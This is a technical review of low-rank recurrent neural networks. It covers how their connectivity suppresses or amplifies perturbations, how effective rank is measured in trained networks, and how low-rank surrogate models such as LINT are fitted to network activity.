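A small calculation explains both results. Here m̂ and n̂ are m and n scaled to length one. Without the random weights and with s = 10, a constant input along n̂ produces n̂ + 10m̂, which is about ten times as long as the input. Noise has some component in every direction, including n̂, so the response to it is concentrated along m̂. An input along m̂ has no component along n̂, so the response settles at m̂, as it would without connections.

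The network suppresses the input m̂ − n̂/10, which is less than 6 degrees from m̂. The loop multiplies the input's n̂ component by ten and adds the result along m̂, which cancels m̂ and leaves only −n̂/10. The input m̂ + n̂/10, tilted equally far to the other side, produces 2m̂ + n̂/10, about twice its own size. In this network, tilting the input by less than 12 degrees can therefore change the response from tenfold suppression to a doubling.

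Wan and Rosenbaum acknowledge in an appendix that input along the plain output direction was not suppressed in this network, so they had to add the correction. With random weights, the correction has a second term, which depends on how those weights transform n̂. They are correct that a strongly low-rank network near a stable state always suppresses some input close to each dominant output direction, but for non-normal weights that input must be finely tuned. An experimenter who tested a trained network with its leading left singular vector could easily find no suppression.

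### EP matrices

With more than one loop, the effect on a perturbation depends on whether the network reads from the same set of directions that it writes to. The output vectors span the column space of the low-rank part, and the selection vectors span its row space. A matrix whose column space and row space are the same is called an EP matrix, a name sometimes said to stand for "equal projectors". Every normal matrix is EP, but some EP matrices are far from normal.

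Wan and Rosenbaum measure partial coincidence with the matrix P = VᵀU, whose entries are the cosines of the angles between the right and left singular vectors of the low-rank part. For rank one, P is the single number λ/s. They prove that if no singular value of P is close to zero, slow, independent noise produces a response spread over many directions. The proof assumes that the dominant singular values of the weight matrix are large and that the resting state is stable. They could not prove the converse, that a small singular value of P always makes a few directions dominate the response, but all their simulations of strongly low-rank networks were consistent with it.

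A rank-two example shows why this condition is more informative than the eigenvalues. Let one loop read direction 2 and write to direction 1 with strength 10, and let another read direction 1 and write to direction 2 with strength −10. Neither loop reads its own output, so each has an overlap of zero. But activity along direction 1 drives negative activity along direction 2, which in turn drives negative activity along direction 1. The response to a constant input along direction 1 therefore settles at a tenth of the input's size, almost all of it along direction 2. The eigenvalues are ±10i, so their real parts are zero and do not indicate the suppression. In simulations of such a network, noise produced high-dimensional activity, as the condition on P predicts.

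Many natural networks nearly meet the condition. If average weights depend only on which groups two units belong to, the network typically both reads and writes patterns that are uniform within each group. In a simulated cortical network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, a uniform input to each group evoked a response more than 13 times weaker than a random input did. In another network, where nearby units inhibited each other most, spatially smooth inputs evoked responses more than 7 times weaker than disordered inputs did.

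The argument about groups requires the table of average weights between groups to have full rank. This fails in a case that matters for cortex, when excitatory and inhibitory neurons receive the same average weights from each group and the table has rank one. The recurrent weights then respond to roughly the difference between the two groups' activity but produce a pattern in which both groups rise together. The weight matrix's column and row spaces no longer coincide, so the network can amplify strongly.

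### Transient growth

Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, analyse the smallest network of this kind, with one excitatory and one inhibitory unit. Both units receive a weight w from the excitatory unit and −gw from the inhibitory one, where g is now the relative strength of inhibition. With w = 5 and g = 1.2, λ = −1. If a brief push raises both units by 1, its effect decays twice as fast as it would without connections. If the push instead raises the excitatory unit by 1 and lowers the inhibitory unit by 1, then after 0.7τ the units are 3.25 and 2.25 above their unperturbed values, respectively. The feedback is negative in both cases, but the second push has a large reading, so the loop turns it into a much larger rise in both units before the feedback can remove it.

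This is non-normal amplification, which is easiest to calculate when λ = 0. By the rank-one solution, a push of length one along n creates activity along m of length s (t/τ) e^(−t/τ), which peaks at t = τ with a value of 0.37s, or 0.37·‖m‖‖n‖/N. When s is 10, a push of length 1 becomes a disturbance of length 3.7, almost entirely along m. The disturbance remains larger than the original push until about 3.6τ, by which time a push orthogonal to n would have shrunk to less than 3% of its initial size. With τ = 10 ms, the activity stays amplified for about 36 ms, even though the eigenvalues of the weight matrix are all zero.

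A network can have non-orthogonal eigenvectors without amplifying any perturbation. Bondanelli and Ostojic show that some perturbation grows if and only if the symmetric part of the weights, (J + Jᵀ)/2, has an eigenvalue above 1. For rank-one weights, the largest such eigenvalue is (λ + s)/2. In the three-unit network, where λ = 0.5 and s = 4.5, it is 2.5, which explains the growth seen there. If m and n are orthogonal, λ is 0 and the condition becomes s > 2. A network with orthogonal vectors and s = 1 is therefore non-normal, but every perturbation shrinks from the start.

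At λ = 0, the push that initially grows fastest lies halfway between m and n. A push along n first shrinks slightly because activity along m takes time to build up, and it exceeds its original length only if s is above about 2.5. As s increases, the push with the largest eventual response moves closer to n.

Purely random weights can also amplify in a stable network, but only when g, the strength of the random part, is between about 0.71 and 1, where activity is already slowing down. A rank-one component can amplify far from instability, but a network can hold only a limited number of them. Bondanelli and Ostojic estimate that a network of N units can hold about N/s² randomly chosen components of strength s before it becomes unstable, so 1,000 units can hold only about ten components of strength 10.

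### Aligned and oblique networks

The networks so far had weights chosen by hand. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) found both persistent and suppressed directions in trained networks. They could select between two regimes by changing the size of the readout weights before training.

Their networks read the output directly from the state as z = w·x, which equals the length of w times the length of x times the correlation between them. The task fixes the output, and noise during training rules out solutions with very small activity, so if w is long, the correlation has to be low. Training that started with readout vectors of length 1/√N, about 0.04 for their 512 units, led to aligned networks, whose output lies along the leading principal components. Training that started with length 1, a common default in machine-learning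 software, led to oblique networks, whose output comes mostly from directions with little variance. This held for all five tasks they tried, even though training could change the readout weights.

In one task, the network had to generate a rotation in one of two directions. The first two principal components reconstructed the output of an aligned network with an R² of 0.99. For an oblique network, the first two components gave an R² of 0.005, and a good reconstruction took eight.

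Schuessler and colleagues then shifted the state of each network at a single moment and let it run on. A push along the first principal component had visible long-term effects on the output of both networks, but a push along the readout vector had such effects only in the aligned network. In the oblique network, the push along the readout vector caused a much larger immediate jump in the output than the push along the principal component, but the network later produced the same output as an undisturbed copy. Across the five tasks, aligned networks were about equally susceptible to the two kinds of push, while oblique networks were much less susceptible to pushes along the readout vector.

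These perturbations were large. The illustrated one had a length of 34 in a network of 256 units, or about 2 per unit, which is enough to saturate a hyperbolic tangent. The result is good evidence that the suppression persists outside the linear range, but it does not test the linear formulas closely.

Two feedback loops explain the difference. A positive loop sustains the activity that the task needs, and in an oblique network it is nearly orthogonal to the readout. Long readout weights also magnify any noise along w, so training gradually adds a negative loop there. In a linear network that starts without connections, Schuessler and colleagues could solve for its growth. The new component has both its output vector and its selection vector along the line of w, and its overlap after k training steps is

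λ₋ = 1 − (1 + 3ησ²k)^(1/3)

where η is the learning rate and σ² the strength of the noise. This is the same symmetric, negative arrangement as in Wan and Rosenbaum's first network, but here gradient descent produces it.

Because of the cube root, the network learns to reduce noise much more slowly than it learns the correct average output. The noise in the output falls as 1/(1 − λ₋), so reducing its variance tenfold takes more than 140 times as many steps as halving it. Two networks that perform equally well on average could therefore differ a great deal in how they handle a perturbation, because one trained for longer. Training with long readout weights but without noise gave fragile solutions, some of them still chaotic.

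In a nonlinear network, saturation weakens the negative loop by dividing its overlap by that of the positive loop, λ₊, as at the distant resting states described earlier. With λ₋ = −5 and λ₊ = 5, a push along the negative loop decays with time constant τ/2, rather than the τ/6 calculated from the raw weights.

Evidence for the two regimes in brains is suggestive at best. In recordings from monkeys turning a pedal, the correlation between motor cortex activity and the fitted readout was 0.04 to 0.07. It was 0.17 to 0.23 when monkeys moved a cursor through a brain-computer interface, with a readout that experimenters typically chose to match the leading activity patterns. The correlation was higher in the cursor experiments, as expected, but the gap was much smaller than in the simulations, and the correlation also depends on the number of neurons recorded.

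### Reconciling suppression, growth and decay

These results agree with the basic decay calculation because, in a linear network, the steady response to a constant input equals the response to a brief push of the same pattern, integrated over all later times and divided by τ. When λ = −10, the negative loop makes a brief push along m decay 11 times faster than usual without reducing its initial size, so the steady response to a constant input is 1/11 as large as it would be without the loop. In the crossed rank-two network, a brief push rotates between two directions, completing a cycle every 0.63τ, while its length decays with the ordinary time constant. It lasts as long as an unread push would, but its positive and negative phases cancel in the integral that gives the steady response.

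The speed of the input matters for the same reason. Noise that changes much faster than the loop can react passes through regardless of the weights. For noise that contains all frequencies equally, the formulas of Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues give an elevenfold drop in variance along m when λ = −10, compared with a 121-fold drop for slow noise. With the same equal-frequency noise at λ = 0 and s = 10, one direction has about 51 times the variance it would have without connections, another has about half, and the rest are unchanged. Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues show that some suppression accompanies the amplification even when the overlap is positive.

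The scaling of the weights explains much of the remaining disagreement. In the theory of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, entries of the low-rank part shrink as 1/N, so s and λ stay moderate in large networks. In the balanced cortical models that interest Wan and Rosenbaum, average weights shrink only as 1/√N. One of their networks has 200 units and an average weight of −0.5/√N, which gives λ ≈ −7. With 20,000 units, the same scaling gives λ ≈ −71. A stable network cannot have positive overlaps that large, so suppression dominates. When Wan and Rosenbaum reduced the symmetric part to a strength of −0.5, with almost no random weights, suppression was mild, and at +0.5 the network amplified aligned input. The formula gives factors of 0.67 and 2 for these two cases. Low-rank suppression therefore results from strong weights combined with stability, and networks with weak low-rank weights need not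 show it.

The table gives the predictions for linear networks without random weights. The numbers for steady input are the length of the response divided by the length of the input. This ratio would always be 1 in an unconnected network.

| Angle between m and n | Overlap λ | Strength s | Brief push of length 1 along n | Steady input along n | Steady input along m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.9 | 0.9 | Fades with time constant 10τ | 10 | 10 |
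| 85° | 0.9 | 10 | Peaks at 7.7 after 2.6τ | 100 | 10 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | Shrinks from the start | 1.4 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 10 | Peaks at 3.7 after τ | 10 | 1 |
| 96° | −1 | 10 | Peaks at 2.5 after 0.7τ | 5 | 0.5 |
| 180° | −10 | 10 | Fades with time constant τ/11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Crossed rank-two loops | ±10i (eigenvalues) | 10 and 10 | Circles while fading with time constant τ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two networks with λ = 0.9 have the same slowest time constant, but their steady responses to input along n differ tenfold. The two with λ = 0 also have the same slowest time constant, but only one amplifies a brief push. Reporting a trained network's eigenvalues without its singular values would therefore not distinguish between the networks in either pair.

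In a nonlinear network, all of these quantities should be computed from the effective connectivity at the current state. Wan and Rosenbaum demonstrated this with a model of infections spreading among 637 high-school students, based on measured contacts. An input along the dominant direction of the effective connectivity at the model's resting state had an effect less than a tenth as strong as that of a random input. The suppression disappeared when they used the dominant direction of the contact matrix instead.

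## How to measure whether a trained network relies on low-rank weights

The formulas so far assume that we know which components matter. In a trained network we have to find them first, and how many we find depends heavily on the method. In context-dependent integration, a common test task, a cue determines which of two noisy signals the network adds up and which it ignores. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic solved it with hand-designed weights of rank two. For networks trained on versions of this task without a limit on rank, published counts of the important components range from 4 to 88. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of which matrix to analyze and which measure to use, rather than from differences between the networks.

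### The trained weights or the change that training made

Training starts from random weights W₀ and adds a change ΔW, so the trained matrix is W = W₀ + ΔW. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) analysed W₀ and ΔW separately. They trained 256-unit networks on context-dependent integration, a flip-flop task and delayed discrimination. In the flip-flop task, the network remembers the sign of the latest pulse on each of two channels. In delayed discrimination, it reports which of two pulses, separated by a pause, was larger.

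They then kept only the R strongest terms of ΔW, added them to the unchanged W₀ and measured the loss, the error that training minimises. When training started from zero weights, the loss vanished at rank 2 for the flip-flop task, 4 for context-dependent integration and 6 for delayed discrimination. When it started from random weights, 2 to 10 terms brought the loss below 5% of its initial value.

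W itself stayed full-rank because W₀ is much larger than the change, ΔW. The size of W₀ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is g√N, or 14.4 for 256 units at g = 0.9, whereas the size of ΔW does not grow with N. The same contrast appeared in an LSTM network.

But the random weights still matter to the task. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ and left ΔW unchanged, performance fell sharply on all three tasks, except where the initial weights were very weak. ΔW works together with the particular random weights that training started from, as in the correlated networks described earlier. ΔW is the right matrix for finding the low-rank part, but a perturbation passes through W₀ + ΔW, so predicting how it spreads requires both. If nobody kept the initial weights or the random seed that generated them, only W is available, and its rank will usually look much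 higher than that of ΔW.

### Why gradient descent changes few directions

Schuessler and colleagues explained the low rank with a linear network that receives a constant input along a pattern b and must bring its output to a target ẑ. The readout weights w and the pattern b are random and stay fixed. The steady output is z = w·(1 − W)⁻¹b, and gradient descent changes the weights at the rate

dW/dq = (ẑ − z) (1 − Wᵀ)⁻¹ w bᵀ (1 − Wᵀ)⁻¹

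where q is training time, the learning rate times the number of steps. The right-hand side is a column multiplied by a row, so the change at any instant has rank one.

When training starts from zero weights, the first weight change is proportional to w bᵀ. Its output vector is the readout w and its selection vector is the input pattern b, so it passes the input straight to the output. In a large network, w and b are almost orthogonal, so their overlap is near zero. Training therefore improves the output at first without making any perturbation last longer. Non-zero eigenvalues appear only at second order in q.

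All later changes are also combinations of w and b, so the total change has rank at most two. The second singular value grows only as q³. With a target of 0.5, their formulas give singular values of about 0.41 and 0.01 at q = 1. The second component is still small when the network has nearly solved the task.

Random initial weights change the vectors but not this argument. The selection vector becomes the activity that the input already evokes in the random network, and the output vector becomes the direction in which extra steady input would change the output most. Both depend on W₀, which explains the shuffling result. At g = 0.6, the first-order theory predicts that learning is 2.4 times as fast as from zero weights and needs a change only 0.64 times as large. Shuffling W₀ afterwards would bring back about 35% of the initial loss. (The simulations agreed with the shuffling formula only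 roughly, especially for large targets.)

In *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick (2023) extended the explanation to nonlinear networks of finite size. They define a vector a(t), which measures how much a small perturbation of the state at time t in a trial would change the final loss. The gradient is the sum over time of a(t) φ(x(t))ᵀ, where φ(x(t)) is the vector of rates. Gradient descent therefore adds output vectors along directions where a perturbation would affect the task, and selection vectors along patterns of rates that the network has produced. If either a(t) or the rates vary strongly in only a few directions, the gradient has only a few large singular values. In their simulations, the singular values of both a(t) and the rates fell roughly exponentially, even in a chaotic network.

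They also show that in linear networks, the trained weights have an exact rank of at most 2R + m + d, where R is the rank of the initial weights, m is the number of inputs and d is the number of outputs. With one input, one output and zero initial weights, the bound is two, as before. If the initial weights are random and full-rank, the bound is useless and only the argument about singular values applies.

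*KPFlow* (2025) reports on 500 networks with random weights of strength g between 0 and 3. Networks with larger g had higher-dimensional activity after training, but a central factor in the gradient calculation kept a very low effective rank throughout.

Some tasks require activity to persist, and for these gradient descent has to create an outlier eigenvalue. According to *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025), when a linear network with small initial weights learns to integrate noise, a few equations that track a single outlier eigenvalue describe the whole course of learning. Learning a damped oscillation requires a complex-conjugate pair of them.

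### Counting singular values

Many measures turn the chosen matrix's singular values into one number. Suppose the matrix of a 100-unit network has one singular value of 10, one of 5 and 98 of 0.5. In the definitions below, sums run over all singular values s, and s₁ is the largest.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | Number of singular values above zero | 100 |
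| Stable rank | Σs² / s₁² | 1.5 |
| Participation ratio | (Σs²)² / Σs⁴ | 2.1 |
| Nuclear rank | Σs / s₁ | 6.4 |
| 90% energy rank | Fewest leading terms that hold 90% of Σs² | 41 |
| Entropy rank | exp(−Σ p ln p), with p = s/Σs | 67 |
| 99% energy rank | Fewest leading terms that hold 99% of Σs² | 95 |

The ninety-eight weak terms together hold 16% of the energy (the sum of squared singular values). They have little effect on the stable rank and the participation ratio, but the 99% energy rank includes nearly all of them. Saying that the effective rank is low therefore means little without naming the measure.

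In *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) list seven effective ranks and prove that the stable rank never exceeds the nuclear rank, which never exceeds the entropy rank. Across 679 real networks, from brain wiring to food webs, the stable rank was generally less than a tenth of the number of nodes. They still advise caution because effective ranks are often a sizeable fraction of the number of nodes.

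A measured value also needs a baseline. A large N × N matrix of independent random weights has a stable rank of N/4 and a participation ratio of N/2, so the weight matrix of a 256-unit network with a stable rank of 64 is no closer to low rank than a random one.

Random weights can also hide a trained component in a plot of singular values. The singular values of the random weights fill the range from 0 to 2g, and a rank-one term independent of those weights stands out only if its own singular value exceeds g. The earlier theory of correlated weights shows that, at g = 0.8, a component of size 0.41 can be enough to hold an outlier eigenvalue at 0.9 and so determine which activity lasts. This component could easily go unnoticed, because adding it moves each singular value by at most 0.41 and the random weights' singular values already extend to 1.6.

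Effective ranks are most useful for comparing networks by a single measure. For example, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* that networks in which pooled activity divides each unit's input ended training with lower effective ranks than standard gated networks.

Unlike these measures, the functional rank depends on what the network does. It is the smallest rank to which a matrix can be cut while the network still performs its task to a stated standard. This can be much higher than the rank needed to keep most of the matrix's energy. In a non-recurrent network described in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), cutting the main weight matrices to rank 50 kept about 88% of their energy but left performance at chance. Performance began to recover only at rank 80 to 100.

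### Operative dimensions

Even functional rank depends on the order in which components are kept. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained networks of 100 units to perform context-dependent integration and to generate sine waves. They then truncated W itself, keeping only the terms with the largest singular values, and counted a network as intact if its error was at most four times that of the full network. Their example networks needed 88 terms for integration and 86 for sine waves.

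Adding terms did not steadily improve performance. At rank 60, one integration network chose correctly in two test conditions, but with the 61st term it gave the same answer in both. That term noticeably changed the recurrent dynamics only near the start of the trial, but this was enough to send the state towards the wrong endpoint.

They therefore ranked directions by their effect on the network's next step. At each of more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories, they looked for the unit vector a whose removal from the output side of the weights (replacing W with W − a(aᵀW)) would change the next state most. They weighted these directions by the size of that change, pooled them across states and extracted the principal directions, which they call operative dimensions.

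If r is the vector of rates at a given state, removing the output direction a from W changes the next state by an amount proportional to |a·Wr|. The change is largest when a points along Wr, the recurrent input at that state. The operative dimensions on the output side are therefore the main directions of the recurrent input during the task. A singular value measures how strongly W amplifies activity along the corresponding selection direction, whether or not such activity ever occurs. For instance, a term with a singular value of 10 contributes only 0.1 if the rates have a component of 0.01 along its selection direction, while a term with a singular value of 0.5 contributes 0.5 if the component is 1.

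Fifteen operative dimensions were enough for context-dependent integration, and 29 were enough for sine waves. A similar search on the selection side found 27 and 41 dimensions, respectively. Directions found from states along trajectories in one context worked poorly in the other, but directions found from trials with one choice worked fairly well for the other choice.

This shows that the networks use only a small part of their weights on the task, but it is weak evidence that they would respond to perturbations as low-rank networks do. The number of output-side dimensions cannot exceed the number of directions in which the rates vary at the sampled states, so a network with full-rank weights and low-dimensional activity would also pass the test. Krause and colleagues note that the reduced weights are certain to reproduce the dynamics only at the sampled states, and directions found from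 random states worked much worse.

A perturbation usually moves the state away from those samples. Weights rebuilt from the output-side dimensions still transmit the perturbation, but they remove any response outside the usual directions, so they can underestimate how far it spreads. Weights rebuilt from the selection-side dimensions don't transmit changes in rates orthogonal to those dimensions, even if the full network would amplify them.

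### Weak components that correct errors

The path-integration agents of Hawes and Nolan are the strongest case against discarding weak components. On half the trials along the track, no cue marked the reward zone, so the agent had to work out its position from its speed. The main agent was trained with reinforcement learning and had 512 units with no leak and ReLU activations, which set negative inputs to zero.

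The two largest singular values averaged 5.2 times the mean of the others. Activity along their output directions followed location closely and contained almost no information about speed. A low-rank account of this network therefore looks promising, but the five-term version repeatedly stopped after passing the zone, even though it still earned most of the rewards.

The agent's failures were larger at speeds it had not met in training. At half the usual speed, an agent with 128 terms no longer earned any rewards on uncued trials. At double speed, a rank-8 agent had a higher reward score than at normal speed, but its first stops were systematically misplaced. The agent needed more than 128 terms to match the full network's stopping accuracy.

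The weak terms also explain why the full network recovered from a one-step change in the speed signal while a network cut to two terms did not. With two terms, the size and sign of the remaining error depended on the agent's location. Keeping four terms reduced the error, but matching the full network took more than 224 terms.

The ReLU must contribute to this. The output directions of a singular value decomposition are orthogonal, so in a linear network, removing the weak terms for one step would not change the next activity along the two leading directions. In the real network, the weak terms help determine which units the ReLU sets to zero, which affects activity along every direction. A linear calculation that kept only the leading terms would miss the correction.

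Hawes and Nolan also tabulated how strongly each component responds to activity along each component's output direction. This table is another form of the overlap matrix, and its diagonal entries are the components' own overlaps. Setting the overlap of either leading component to zero, in a test run at half speed, eliminated rewards on uncued trials, whereas doing the same to components from the fourth onwards had no effect. Removing the inputs from later components to either leading one also quickly reduced uncued rewards to nothing.

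Unlike truncation, the last of these edits leaves the weak components in place. It changes the selection vector of a leading component so that this component no longer responds to activity along the weak ones. The two leading components thus depend on activity outside their own output directions, and a push along a weak component can still disturb the location estimate.

A second agent learned to navigate a two-dimensional maze. With rank-64 weights, it earned the maximum reward, but it took less efficient routes than with full weights, and its location was harder to decode. After a one-step change of speed, the error in the leading component was below 0.2 units with full weights and above 1.0 with rank-two weights.

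Hawes and Nolan conclude that high-rank connectivity has a function of its own, and the perturbation results support this. The rank figures are harder to interpret because they come from truncating the trained weights W, not the learned change ΔW. The agents started from the default random weights of a standard software library, equivalent to g of about 0.58 here, so truncation removed parts of W₀ along with learned structure. Training might have made a low-rank change that relies on the random weights for its corrections, as in the shuffling experiment. Truncating ΔW alone would test this. The distinction matters little for predicting how perturbations spread, since the network depends on the weak terms either way.

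### A network that needs 32 components

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) describes a network whose trained weights are functionally low-rank. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, one symbol per step, and outputs the sum of the numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing by 113). It has 256 units and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

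The network kept 100% accuracy with only 32 components in its recurrent weights and 12 in each of its other weight matrices. With only the remaining components, accuracy fell to 0.885%, the one-in-113 rate expected by chance. The other matrices need 12 components because the network represents each input as points on circles, using six frequencies, and each frequency needs a sine and a cosine. The recurrent weights need more, and Rangamani found no simple match between their components and the frequencies.

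Those 32 components hold 89.4% of the "energy", which Rangamani calculates by adding up the singular values without squaring them. In the 100-unit example above, reaching 89.4% takes 87 terms by that definition and 37 if the singular values are squared first.

This is good evidence that a trained W can be functionally low-rank without any constraint on its rank. It provides little evidence about persistence, because the network reads only three symbols and activity passes through the recurrent weights only twice.

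### Which tasks need more components

| Network | Units | Matrix cut | Standard | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuessler and colleagues, three tasks | 256 | ΔW, with W₀ kept | Loss below 5% of its initial value | 2–10 |
| Krause and colleagues, integration | 100 | W | Error at most 4 times that of the full network | 88 by singular value; 15 or 27 operative |
| Krause and colleagues, sine waves | 100 | W | Same | 86 by singular value; 29 or 41 operative |
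| Rangamani, modular addition | 256 | W | 100% accuracy | 32 |
| Hawes and Nolan, track | 512 | W | Over 75% of rewards | 5 |
| Hawes and Nolan, track | 512 | W | Over 99% of rewards | At least 224 |
| Hawes and Nolan, new speeds | 512 | W | Stopping accuracy of the full network | More than 128 |

Networks with few inputs and outputs that make a choice or hold one of a few memories tend to need few components. These tasks tolerate small errors because the network returns to the same resting state despite them. The number of components rises with the number of signals. When Krause and colleagues trained networks to produce one to five sine waves at once, each extra wave added operative dimensions. Separate contexts also add components, since they use partly separate directions.

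The highest numbers come from a task in which small errors accumulate, the input keeps changing and the score rewards precision. The learning method could also matter, and Hawes and Nolan say it is unclear why reinforcement learning leads to this mixture of strong and weak components. Nobody has yet trained networks on all these tasks with the same size, initial weights and learning method, so the comparison between tasks is only suggestive.

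### How a rank measurement can mislead about perturbations

A term can be too weak to affect any measure of effective rank and still determine whether a perturbation fades. Suppose unit 2 drives unit 1 with strength 10 and unit 1 drives unit 2 with strength 0.1. The singular values are 10 and 0.1, so a single term holds 99.99% of the energy. With that term alone, a push of 1 to unit 2 produces a response in unit 1 that peaks at 3.7 after one time constant and then fades. In the full network, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the same push leaves units 1 and 2 at 5 and 0.5 indefinitely. Thibeault and colleagues show that for a linear system, the error of a truncated model at any one moment, relative to the size of the state, is at most the first discarded singular value. That bound is only 0.1 here, but the loop between the units feeds the error back over time, so the truncated model wrongly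 predicts that the perturbation fades.

Passing the task also doesn't show that a truncated network responds to perturbations as the full network does, because the task tests only states that the undisturbed network visits and only differences that reach the output. Conversely, the rank-61 network of Krause and colleagues failed some trials because of a small local error, but it may still have accurately predicted the effects of perturbations elsewhere.

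A component's size is also weak evidence of its function. Dräger (2026) found this in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* by deleting groups of non-normal couplings, the one-way influences between activity patterns that allow transient growth. In one network that had learned to replay a sequence, deleting the couplings among its less persistent patterns left accuracy at 100%. Deleting those from the less persistent to the most persistent patterns reduced accuracy to 64%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In networks trained to generate sine waves, deleting the couplings among the less persistent patterns raised the error to more than twice that of a constant output. A rank measured in one trained network is therefore a poor guide to another, even one with the same architecture.

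Finally, a rank computed from the weights ignores the slopes of the units. Multiplying the columns of W by the slopes cannot raise its algebraic rank, but it can change which components are strongest. In the 100-unit example, if every unit that provides input to the strongest component were saturated, with a slope of 0.05, that component's singular value would fall from 10 to 0.5, the same as those of the weak components. For a small perturbation, the relevant effective rank is therefore the rank of the effective connectivity at the state where the perturbation arrives.

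The more direct approach is to choose the rank by comparing how the full and truncated networks respond to a perturbation. One starts both networks from the same state, applies the same perturbation, and measures each response against that network's own unperturbed run. One then adds components to the truncated network until the two responses agree in duration, reach and effect on the output. The rank at which they agree may be far from the functional rank. It applies only to the perturbations tested and only to truncation, since a low-rank model fitted to the network's activity may need fewer components.

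## Fitting a low-rank model to a trained network

An alternative to truncating the original weight matrix is to train a surrogate model, a separate low-rank network that reproduces the original network's activity. A surrogate often needs fewer components than truncation, and researchers can fit one to a circuit whose weights nobody has measured. But ordinary activity does not constrain most of each selection vector, and the selection vectors determine which perturbations spread.

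### The LINT procedure

Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, introduced a method called Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories, or LINT. For a trained network it works as follows:

1. Run the network on trials that cover the task's inputs and record every unit over time. Set some conditions aside.
2. Choose a rank R, starting from 1, and create a network with one unit for each recorded unit. Its free parameters are R output vectors, R selection vectors and one input vector for each input signal.
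3. Give this network the same inputs as the original and compute the loss Σ[φ(xᵢ(t)) − φ(x̂ᵢ(t))]², where x̂ is the surrogate's state and the sum runs over conditions, units and times. Reduce the loss by gradient descent.
4. Measure the fit on the conditions set aside, and raise the rank until the fit stops improving.
5. Attach the original readout weights and check that the surrogate performs the task, which was not part of the loss.

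Because the units correspond one to one, the surrogate also predicts what silencing particular units will do.

Valente and colleagues first applied LINT to 512-unit networks of known low rank to test whether it recovers the right weights. In the delayed match-to-sample task, a network reports whether two stimuli separated by a pause are the same.

| Measure | Decision making | Context-dependent decision making | Working memory | Delayed match-to-sample |
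|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fit to trajectories (R²) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Correlation of weights | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Correlation of determined connectivity | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The surrogates reproduced the activity well and performed the tasks, but their weights resembled the true ones only loosely. The last row compares the determined connectivity, the part of the weights that unperturbed activity can determine, which Valente and colleagues call "effective connectivity". They obtained it by removing from each selection vector the component orthogonal to the output and input vectors. For this part, the match is almost perfect in three of the four tasks. Delayed match-to-sample has the best fit to the trajectories but the worst match of weights on both measures, so a high R² does not guarantee that even the determined part is right.

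### Surrogates for networks without a rank limit

Valente and colleagues then fitted low-rank surrogates to ordinary full-rank networks. For context-dependent decision making, a rank-1 surrogate reproduced the original network's trajectories and choices, and further components added little. Truncated versions of the original weights needed rank 4 or 5 to do as well, and a much higher rank with some training settings. Delayed match-to-sample required a rank-2 surrogate.

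A fitted model can do better because it does not have to reuse the original components. In the earlier example of correlated random weights, keeping only the rank-one part would make the predicted time constant five times too short. A fitted rank-one model can correct this by having a larger overlap. But the fitted model has no random background, so it predicts that an unread perturbation decays with exactly the unit time constant, which is too fast for a network with strong random weights.

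The rank found with LINT also depends on the task. In the K-back task, a network receives a series of 1s and −1s and must output the value it received K steps ago, so it has to store at least K bits. The required rank rose only in proportion to K, which is encouraging because the number of possible memory contents doubles with each extra bit.

Experiments record only some of a circuit's neurons. Valente and colleagues fitted surrogate networks to random subsets of the units in a full-rank network, and rank-one surrogates still reproduced the trajectories well with as few as 1% of the units. Surrogates without a rank limit were slightly better when all units were available but performed worse with small subsets.

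This robustness does not carry over directly to perturbations. To reproduce the correct time constant with 1% of the units, the surrogate needs the same overlap from a hundredth of the terms, so each recorded unit represents about a hundred. The surrogate's predicted response to perturbing one unit is therefore about a hundred times too large, unless it is scaled by the fraction of units recorded.

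LINT also gave usable fits to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing a context-dependent task. On 8 of the 72 conditions, which were held out from fitting, rank-one surrogates reached an R² of 0.66 for one monkey and 0.57 for the other. Before fitting, Valente and colleagues averaged the activity over trials, smoothed it with a 50 ms window and kept only the top 12 principal components. These steps are sensible for finding the main dynamics, but they discard small and brief fluctuations that might have shown how the circuit responds to a perturbation.

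### What unperturbed activity leaves open

Take a rank-one network with a single input signal, and let it start from rest. Its state is always a mixture of two patterns:

x(t) = κ(t) m + v(t) b

Here b is the input vector, v(t) is the input signal after smoothing by the leak, and κ(t) is the amount of activity that the loop has produced along m. Putting this into the network equation gives

τ dκ/dt = −κ + n·φ(κm + vb)/N

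The selection vector n appears only in the last term. With linear units, that term equals κ(n·m/N) + v(n·b/N), so even a noiseless recording of every unit determines only the dot products of n with m and b.

Now split n into n∥, which lies in the plane of m and b, and n⊥, which is orthogonal to both. The trajectories determine n∥ and are identical for every choice of n⊥. But the network's reading of a perturbation is

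a₀ = n∥·δx(0)/N + n⊥·δx(0)/N

The second term is zero if the perturbation stays in the plane. If the perturbation leaves the plane, the second term can be any size, and the fit provides no information about it.

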